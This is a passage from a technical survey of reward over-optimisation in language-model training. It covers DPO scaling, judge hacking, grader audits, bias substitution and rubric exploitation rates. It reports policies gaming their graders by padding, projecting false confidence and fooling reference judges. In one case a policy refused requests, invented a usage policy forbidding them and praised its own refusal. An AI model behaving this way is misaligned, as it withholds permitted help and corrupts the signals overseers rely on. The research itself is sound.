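Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and a coefficient controls how far the policy may move. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation still occurs without a separate grader. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the coefficient. In place of a gold reward, they used the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

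Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. When the coefficient let the model move far, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model hardly did when trained with IPO.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show that the formula needs a logarithm.

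In DPO, the decline has a different cause. The loss depends only on the answers that appear in the comparisons, so many policies can have the same loss. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the data contain one comparison that favours A over B and one that favours B over A. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does a policy that nearly always gives C, which appears in neither comparison. Training statistics don't help detect this, since accuracy on the preference pairs bore no clear relation to the win rate among models of the same size. An outside judge is therefore even more necessary than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

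### How much movement the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, along with a rule for how far to let the policy move.

Suppose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the starting policy chooses answers without regard to reward. For a KL budget K, a standard inequality from information theory then limits the gain in gold reward to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The gain can therefore grow at most in proportion to d, the square root of KL, which makes d a natural scale.

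The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only some fraction p of them is relevant to any given prompt. Even with perfect use of the data, the policy can't do better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates, and the best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Putting the limits together,

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain no more information for the policy to use. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore lets the policy move only about 0.7 nats further before it reaches this limit.

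To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

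This is good evidence that returns to more comparisons diminish fast, but much weaker evidence for the budget rule. The fits predict the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. Best-of-n went up to n = 8,192, a KL of about 8 nats, while log M for the largest dataset is 12.6. Unless p is small, the experiment therefore stopped before the recommended budget. The limit is also flat beyond that budget, so it does not by itself predict a fall in reward. Most importantly, Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so 12.6 nats can't be taken as the stopping point for a GRPO run.

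### Curves from language-model judges

Many developers now train models on scores from a language-model judge, and a stronger judge can serve as the reference. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the grader and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the same answers to prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the grader's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44.

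Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may be more lenient than the other. They look for the two curves moving in opposite directions, which can't be produced by a fixed difference in leniency or by the constant rates of random error described in the first section. They concede that a reference whose errors change as the policy changes could produce this pattern.

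It is more worrying if the policy learns to fool the reference too, because the two curves then never separate. Liu and colleagues repeated Gao's design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller Qwen3 models, trained on its scores, as graders. When the graders gave a score directly, the gold score peaked and then fell, as in Gao's experiments. Larger graders, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. When the graders had also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, both scores rose together, slowly at first and then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

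Liu and colleagues read the answers of one policy whose curves looked like success and found that it had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it and append an assessment praising the refusal. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training, which preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

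Sometimes the reference score shows no initial rise. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems with known answers, using as the reward the verdicts of judges that couldn't see those answers. In one pairing, the share of the policy's answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so for that policy the problem was the judge's verdicts. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even when rewarded with the correct answers.

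### Why the constants don't transfer

Wang also recorded how far each policy had moved, in KL divergence, when exploitation set in. Wang defined this as the point where the share of wrong answers the judge accepted had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion judge reached it at 5.0 to 7.3 nats. A 1.5-billion policy with a 7-billion judge reached it at 13.5 to 15.8 nats, though that range comes from only two runs. A KL limit tuned on one pairing would therefore have been badly wrong for the other.

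KL counts every change to the answers, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose 2% of the starting policy's answers contain a phrase that fools the grader, and training raises the share to 50% without changing anything else. The KL divergence is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.98) ≈ 1.3 nats

If the policy settles on one option in each of ten independent wording choices that used to be even, such as "so" or "therefore", KL rises by 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats, without doing any harm. Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and advise against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation. KL is still a useful horizontal axis within one method and one grader, but a new fit is needed if the grader, training data or method changes.

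### Logging a run

The experiments suggest a procedure that a developer can follow on any run, with or without fitted curves.

1. Before training, choose a fixed set of prompts that the policy won't train on, drawn from the same source as the training prompts. A second set from elsewhere, like Yang's, shows whether any improvement carries over.
2. Freeze the grader, the reference and their instructions. A silent update to either would look like a change in bias.
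3. At step 0 and at every checkpoint, sample fresh answers to those prompts with the same settings as in training, and save them.
4. Score the same answers with both the grader and the reference. If the reference is too expensive for all of them, have it score a random sample and estimate the rest from the grader's scores, as in the prediction-powered method.
5. Record the KL divergence from the starting policy, averaged over the sampled answers and summed over each whole answer. A figure per token is not comparable.
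6. Report both rewards and the bias as changes from step 0, with confidence intervals that treat each prompt as one unit.
7. Read some of the answers.

Measuring from step 0 avoids counting the grader's original errors as exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) starts at step 0 and, every 10 steps, has the policy answer the same 100 problems twice. It records the share of the 200 answers that use a particular loophole, are wrong and still pass the judge.

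Sampling settings matter because reinforcement learning often makes a policy more consistent without making it more capable. In one pairing, Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 23 points in accuracy on randomly sampled answers by step 50. When it always chose its most likely next token, the gain was 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Both measurements are accurate, but only the second shows whether the policy's best guess has improved. Logging both is worthwhile if the budget allows.

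Some developers may prefer to track the grader's agreement with the truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) defines reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the correct ones. But a fall in MCC, like a change in bias, can come from the policy's improvement alone. If the language-model judge in the first section keeps the same error rates, its MCC falls from 0.51 when the policy is right half the time to 0.37 when the policy is right 90% of the time.

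Developers should write down the stopping rule before the run begins, because anyone watching a rising reward curve can easily find a reason to continue. A rule that waits for a clear fall in reference reward may react too late. With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the change per prompt, the 95% interval for a change between two checkpoints is about ±2.5 points. In Yang's medical run, the stronger judge's score fell only about 3 points in the 360 steps after its peak, so such a rule might not have stopped the run until near the end.

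A better rule is to stop when, at two checkpoints in a row, the proxy reward has clearly risen over the previous 200 steps and the reference reward has not. This rule can end a slow but useful run too early, though stopping early near the peak loses little, as the invented curve showed. Each checkpoint should be compared with one a fixed number of steps earlier rather than with the best so far, whose score is partly luck.

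Choosing any threshold requires a pilot run with the same grader. Wang first defined the onset of exploitation at 50% instead of 30%, but the strongest judge's errors levelled off just below 50%, so several runs never reached the threshold. After stopping, the developer can keep the checkpoint with the highest reference reward, but should measure its final score on prompts not used to choose it.

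## What an audit before training can and cannot show

Logging a run reveals overoptimisation only after the developer has paid for the training that caused it. Auditing the grader before training is cheaper. The developer checks the grader's scores on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. Most reward-model benchmarks work this way. An audit is limited because training moves the policy towards answers that the audit distribution may not contain.

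### Biases found on fixed answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models by changing one property of an answer at a time. The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so a reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with and without padding, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance on unpadded answers but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

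The same study added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging only the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores rewards confident wording whether or not the answer is right.

An audit of this kind can lead directly to a repair. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and scaled the difference to a unit vector p. They replaced each activation h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h along p. This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It didn't work well for sycophancy (favouring agreement with the user) or for a preference for the style of particular language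 models.

An auditor who designs each test by hand finds only the biases that someone thought to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model suggest them instead. It reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove one attribute while changing as little else as possible. For each attribute A, the program then calculates

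R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A

An attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model scores it favourably but the judge does not. The program keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations on them and repeats the test. It then tests the remaining attributes on new prompts with three different rewriting models, which makes the result less likely to be an artefact of one rewriter.

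The search covered 20 topics and one reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. It found 17 candidates in 7 topics, and 10 held up on an unseen test set. On political questions, for example, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search found this attribute by accident, after a sampled answer contained a typo. On questions about made-up events, adding invented details raised the average score by 2.52, although the judge preferred those answers in only 16% of pairs.

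A bias confirmed in this way is good evidence of a fault in the grader. Finding no bias is much weaker evidence that the grader is sound, because the search discards any bias that the judge shares. Wang and colleagues also did not train a policy, so their results can't show which of the ten biases a policy would learn to exploit.

### Why a repaired grader can pass and still fail

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a developer finds a length bias and removes it, repeating the audit can't show whether the repair worked, because training may shift to another bias.

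Their argument starts from a regression. Describe each answer by features φ₁ to φ_K, such as its length and how confident it sounds, and find the coefficients that best predict the grader's scores on the audit set:

V ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + g_Kφ_K

The regression coefficients measure how strongly the grader's score, V, depends linearly on each feature. The standard repair subtracts the length term, giving a new score of V − g_L × length, where g_L is the coefficient on length. If the developer reruns the regression on the same audit set, the length coefficient is exactly zero and the others are unchanged, so the repaired grader passes by construction, regardless of how it would behave in training.

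What it does in training depends on the starting policy. As in the first section, the best policy under the KL penalty weights each starting answer by exp(V/β). Take a simple case in which V is exactly linear in the features and the features of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution. Removing the length term then changes the average of any feature F in the trained policy's answers by

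−Cov(F, length) × g_L / β

where the covariance is the one among the starting policy's answers. An invented example has g_L/β = 2, with every feature scaled to a standard deviation of one. Quality is the true reward, and confidence has no effect on it.

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
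| −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | Success |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 | Better answers, with a new bias |
| +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.6 | Bias substitution |
| +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting policy. They share the same grader, repair and audit set, so every audit result is also the same. Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove the general result. They conclude that no score computed from the audit set can distinguish the four outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

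The proof depends on the audit set being separate from the starting policy. A developer who audited the starting policy's own answers would see the correlations in the table. That would improve on most benchmarks, but it wouldn't be enough for real graders, which aren't linear. The grader in the first section's three-answer example looked almost perfect on the starting policy's own answers.

Ranking tests also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a repair doubles every score, the order of the answers and the grader's ranking accuracy stay the same, but under the penalised objective the doubling has the same effect as halving β. GRPO largely avoids this because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

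### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution during training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using scores from the same Skywork reward model that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had searched for biases. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score, with four runs at each setting. Raising the penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the repair.

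Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused the damage. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model scores direct answers above hedged ones, so the result also shows that a bias found in an audit need not appear in training.

The mechanism is less certain, because confidence rose by only 0.04 and a penalty can reduce accuracy in other ways, such as by discouraging the policy from working through a question before answering. A fixed penalty is also cruder than subtracting an estimated reliance. The experiment covers one policy and one reward model.

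Repairs published by other researchers can fail in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested one that adjusts scores for length. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the adjustment. Three of the four had a stronger length bias than before.

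They also reviewed 30 published repairs. In five cases, including two that they re-tested themselves, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 papers report an improvement on the optimised policy's answers but don't report whether other biases grew. The remaining 13 don't measure true reward on those answers. The published evidence therefore can't rule out substitution, but it doesn't show that most of the repairs failed.

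### Testing the answers that optimisation selects

As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose optimising a policy separately against the original and the repaired grader, then comparing the true reward, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. A short GRPO run or best-of-n sampling is enough. They recommend repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting policies, since the same repair can succeed with one and fail with another.

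In the three-answer example, selecting the answers that the grader scores highest exposes a bias that was invisible on average. If the policy writes 64 answers to each prompt, and 2% of its answers are padded wrong ones, then at least one of the 64 is padded for 73% of prompts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). The grader gives a padded answer the highest score on those prompts. Keeping only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt therefore raises the proxy reward from 0.598 to 0.973, while the reference reward falls from 0.600 to 0.274. Only the selected answers need reference scores, so the test requires no more labels than an ordinary audit.

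Even this test covers only the features that someone measures. If a repair passes, Lamparth and colleagues would certify only that it is free of substitution among those features. Their comparison also uses averages, so it can miss a change that makes some answers much more confident and others much less.

### An audit that predicted the kind of failure

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly, which allowed the researchers to compare an audit's predictions with what happened during training.

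The task is to explain access decisions by naming the features that matter. A list of rules allows or blocks each request according to ten features, such as the tool requested, the user's role and any prior violations. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. For example, if a rule blocks any deletion by a user with prior violations, the tool and the user's record determine the decision, and the user's role is irrelevant. The policy's true reward is based on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that are relevant) and recall (how much of a complete minimal reason it cites), with penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

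They then made seven faulty versions of this exact grader and audited them on texts with known faults, such as explanations that omit relevant features or cite irrelevant ones. The audit measured each grader's selection error and signed gap. Selection error is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two texts whose true rewards differ, with a tie counting as half an error. A perfect ranking scores 0 and random choice scores 0.5. The signed gap is grader bias on the audit texts, measured against the exact reward.

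A 4-billion-parameter policy with a true reward of 0.731 trained for 150 steps against each grader. Where a table cell has two values, they come from two runs with different random seeds. A step has no signal when every answer in a group gets the same score.

| Grader | Its fault | Selection error | Final true reward | Steps without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
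| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noise | Misreads whether each feature is cited, 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
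| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a model to read which features are cited | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

Training against these graders had four kinds of outcome: exploitation, loss of signal, dilution and no clear harm.

The policy learned to exploit the sufficiency grader by citing nearly every feature. A set of features is sufficient if it settles the decision whatever the other features are, so adding irrelevant features never makes it insufficient. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. If those three formed the only minimal reason, the explanation's precision was 0.375 and its F1 about 0.55, but the sufficiency grader would have given it full marks. On 96 held-out cases, the true reward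 in the first run fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the proxy reward ended at 0.940. The explanations used fewer words even as they cited more features, so a check on length would have missed the padding. The policy exploited the recall-only grader in the same way.

With the outcome-only grader, nearly every answer stated the right decision and scored 1, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. The true reward barely moved, ending at 0.714. This grader judges decisions reliably but is no better than chance at judging the reasons given for them. Gupta and Joshi point out that an error rate depends on what the developer intends to reward, so a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning.

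Noise weakened the grader's signal. When the grader had a 5% chance of misreading each feature, the policy reached 0.821, close to the exact grader's lower result, but at 15% and 30% it ended below its starting point. These graders scored the policy below its true reward. The result also depended on the optimiser. In an earlier run with 15% noise and no limit on the size of each update, the true reward fell to 0.083.

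The remaining graders did little or no harm, because they mostly ranked explanations correctly. A missing rule can change the decision in 10% of all 124,416 cases yet produce a selection error of only 0.042. The most informative case was the language-model judge, which scored the starting policy's answers at 0.884, far above their true 0.731. The researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it, but the audit found a low selection error and a slightly negative signed gap. Training ended at 0.865, level with the exact grader, though this was only one run.

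### What held up on replication

Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact grader:

damage ≈ k × selection error × share of steps with a signal

with k = 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the selection error in the table gives 1.81 × 0.208 × 82/150 ≈ 0.21, against an actual loss of 0.20. That run helped to fit the formula, so the match isn't a successful prediction. For the outcome-only grader, the formula gives only about half of the actual damage.

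The same four kinds of outcome recurred when the experiments were repeated with different software, a second model family and several training settings. Training against the sufficiency grader did damage in all ten new runs, and in seven of them the damage exceeded two standard errors. Optimistic graders again did more damage for a given selection error, by an estimated factor of 3.2, although the interval for that estimate runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

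The amount of damage did not replicate. The sufficiency grader lowered reward by an average of 0.218 in the original runs, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Both fitted values of k fell to less than a third of the originals. Differences in numerical precision, number of trained parameters and length of training didn't explain the change. The audit is therefore useful for warning about the kind of failure, but the formula shouldn't be used to estimate how much reward a run will lose.

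A test on real access policies shows that a developer who looks only at an average can miss the damage even with an exact reference. The policy trained on sufficiency still cited almost every feature, with a recall of 0.965, and its precision was tied for the lowest of any version tested. Yet it had the highest F1, 0.779, because citing everything scores well on those rules.

### Random noise and persistent mistakes

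The results on noise bear on a wider dispute about how accurate a grader needs to be. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems. With a fixed probability, they reversed the test results for a whole group of answers, drawing the errors afresh each time. At 20% noise, the final score was within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without noise, but the 95% interval for the difference was wide, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 30% noise the score was two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially.

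Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so if each group is reversed with probability p, the expected advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one. At p = 0.2 that is 60%, and the comparisons within the group remain correct on average. Reversing individual answers at a 10% rate gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing whole groups, though only two runs reversed individual answers.

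*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the theory behind this tolerance. Its key quantity, J, is the factor 1 − a − b from the first section, where a is the rate at which the grader passes wrong answers and b is the rate at which it fails correct ones. The paper advises developers to estimate J early, because further training stalls or makes the policy worse when J is zero or negative.

Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not model a grader's persistent blind spots. In a separate test, they replaced the program that runs the code with a language model that predicts whether the code will pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, but the run with the smaller judge looks much more like overoptimisation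 than slow learning. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies persistent errors directly. Before training, it measures where a set of code tests accepts wrong programs on each task, and then it checks which of those errors training rewards.

Selection error doesn't escape the problem when both the grader and the reference give only pass or fail. For a correct answer paired with a wrong one,

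selection error = (a + b) / 2 = (1 − J) / 2

so it contains the same information as J. Egashira and colleagues show that this information can mislead in both directions. One of their checkers failed every correct answer written in English. That was nearly all of them, so J started close to zero and selection error close to 0.5. But the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and went on improving, so the error only delayed training.

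Their near-miss checker from the first section accepted answers in a range on both sides of the true number. When they kept only the half of the range on one side, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained policy did worse. They suggest that one-sided errors push the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Arunkumar and colleagues say that selection error addresses the negative result on error rates. It does on their own task, but if measured on the starting policy's answers to these sums, it would have made the one-sided checker look safer.

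Egashira and colleagues propose a measurement that better accounts for what the policy will learn. For a grader that passes any answer containing a particular word, they score the starting policy's answers with the reference, convert the scores to advantages, and average the advantages of the answers with that word. This average, which they call the conditional advantage, is negative if those answers tend to be worse than the rest. Rewarding "Certainly" led the policy to add the word to working that was mostly sound, and its accuracy levelled off early. Rewarding "python" led to the collapse described in the first section.

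In the tests with three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones usually disappeared during training. The padded answers in the three-answer example are also rare but more dangerous, because they score above correct answers. With a pass-or-fail grader, an exploit can tie with a correct answer but not outscore it.

### Judge accuracy and training value

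In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more accurate of two judges also produces the better policy. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions with rubric graders. One version of the grader marked each criterion true or false, and the other rated it from 0 to 10. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies.

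Ratings led to a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two training judges. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings where accuracy was measured. Ratings probably did better because they produce fewer ties and so leave fewer groups without a signal. Groups without a signal were also the outcome-only grader's problem in the access task.

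The advantage of ratings is not well established, since ratings would win at least 10 of the 16 comparisons about 23% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. Many of the differences are also smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The accuracy labels came from a majority vote of three models, one of which was GPT-OSS-120B itself, so accuracy and final performance aren't fully independent measurements.

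A judge's accuracy and its value for training sometimes fall together. When Zhang and colleagues asked the judge to assess all the criteria in one call instead of separately, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings and the trained policy did better in only six of 16 comparisons. But groups in which all answers got the same score also became more common in every setting, so lower accuracy may not explain the training results. An audit should therefore report the share of such groups alongside accuracy. Measuring this share requires several answers per prompt from the policy that the developer intends to train.

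### Choosing the answers to audit

Lamparth's proof and Arunkumar's predictions are compatible because the proof keeps one grader and changes the starting policy, whereas the access study mostly compared different graders on the same starting policy. One of Arunkumar's replications also kept the grader and changed the starting policy. A Phi model lost only 0.017 under the sufficiency grader when it started at 0.672, but 0.087 after extra preparation had raised its starting score to 0.764. The audit of the grader was identical in both cases, but the more capable starting policy was apparently better able to exploit the grader's fault.

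The audit texts also included the exploit that policies later learned, because Arunkumar and colleagues had written padded explanations into the set beforehand. In the three-answer example, selection error depends heavily on which answers the audit contains. If it contains only correct and plain wrong answers, the grader ranks every pair correctly and its selection error is 0. If the audit draws answers from the starting policy, padded answers make up 0.02 of the 0.40 that are wrong, and selection error is 0.05. If it contains equal numbers of all three types, selection error is 0.5. The grader is the same in all three audits, so a selection error means little without a description of the answers used to measure it.

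The sign of the bias also depends on which answers are graded. Arunkumar's language-model judge was pessimistic on the audit texts and optimistic on the starting policy's own answers. A developer who uses the sign as a warning should measure it on both kinds of text.

A good audit set needs examples written to show behaviours the policy might learn, such as padding, false confidence and invented evidence. Automated searches can turn up more. Best-of-n selection adds exploits that the starting policy already produces occasionally, including some nobody anticipated. If the grader consistently prefers any of these to better answers, the developer should repair or replace the grader before training.

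Passing the audit is harder to interpret, because an exploit can be too rare to appear in it. Suppose the starting policy uses an exploit in one of every 100,000 answers. A best-of-64 test on 1,000 prompts samples 64,000 answers and has about a 53% chance of containing no examples of the exploit. A training run that samples a million answers would produce about ten examples on average, and could reinforce them.

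## Counting wrong verdicts criterion by criterion

If training reinforces an exploit that the audit missed, the developer needs to find out what the grader is rewarding. A rubric helps because it records a separate verdict on each criterion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with choosing between two answers, which merges every consideration into one comparison.

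### From verdicts to a reward

Each criterion k in a rubric has a weight w_k, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. The verdict g_k is 1 if the grader rules that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

reward = [Σ w_k g_k over positive weights + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) over negative weights] / Σ |w_k|

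An answer earns the points for a positively weighted criterion by meeting it, and the points for a negatively weighted one by avoiding the fault it describes. For example, if a rubric gives a weight of 6 to naming the likely cause and −2 to recommending a needless scan, an answer that names the cause but also recommends the scan scores 6/8, or 0.75.

If the reference judges the same criteria and gives verdicts h_k, and all the weights are positive, then

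V − R = Σ w_k (g_k − h_k) / Σ w_k

Grader bias is therefore a weighted sum of errors in single verdicts. Wrong credits raise it and wrongly withheld credits lower it.

### Two graders and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive to run. The earlier *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers the same two domains, reports that rubrics help smaller graders agree with human preferences. The GPT-4o-mini runs test whether a cheap grader with a rubric also gives a reliable training signal.

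The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel scored the same answers as the grader, with the same rubrics and instructions, so any gap between their scores comes from differences in their verdicts.

On the starting policy's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. In medicine, it wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of verdicts and wrongly withheld it on 6.8%. These errors largely cancel, so if every criterion had equal weight, the bias would be only +3.5 points, even though 17% of the verdicts were wrong. The same calculation for science gives +15.4 points.

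Medical and science experts also labelled about 3,200 criteria in each domain, for answers written by GPT-4 models. Mahmoud and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", on a scale of 0 to 100. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. The human labels therefore support treating the panel as more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, but not than GPT-OSS-120B.

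### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart, using three indicators for each criterion:

- Credited: the grader rules that the answer meets the criterion.
- Newly credited: the grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint.
- Unanimously rejected: all three panel judges rule that the answer doesn't meet it.

The exploitation rate is the fraction, by weight, of newly credited criteria that are unanimously rejected.

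The table shows an invented rubric for a question about a swollen calf after a long flight.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel judges rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a blood clot is possible | 10 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Urges same-day care and explains why | 8 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Names three risk factors | 5 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Names the test that confirms a clot | 4 | No | Yes | 2 |
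| Warns against massaging the calf | 3 | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The grader's score rises from 13/30 to 30/30 because it newly credits three criteria, with weights of 8, 5 and 4, for a total of 17. The panel unanimously rejects only the criterion with weight 8, so the exploitation rate is 8/17, or 47%. In the experiment, the numerator and denominator were each summed over all the criteria for 300 held-out prompts.

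All three judges reject the massage warning, but it doesn't count because the grader was already crediting it at the previous checkpoint. Counting only new credits separates what the policy has just learned from errors the grader was already making. But the policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so a credit that disappears and returns is counted as new again. The rate also rises when the policy runs out of genuine improvements, even if wrong credits are no more common than before. A developer should therefore log the total weight of wrong new credits as well as their share.

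The test criterion doesn't count as exploited either, because one judge accepts it. If a majority were enough, the rate would be 12/17, or 71%. Unanimity gives the lowest figure of any voting rule, so Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds on the true rate of wrong credits. This is reasonable if the three judges rarely all reject a valid credit. But the judges' unanimous verdicts matched the experts' labels no better than the single judges did (80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science), so the judges may share many of their errors.

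### How the rate changed during training

| Domain | Grader | Exploitation rate |
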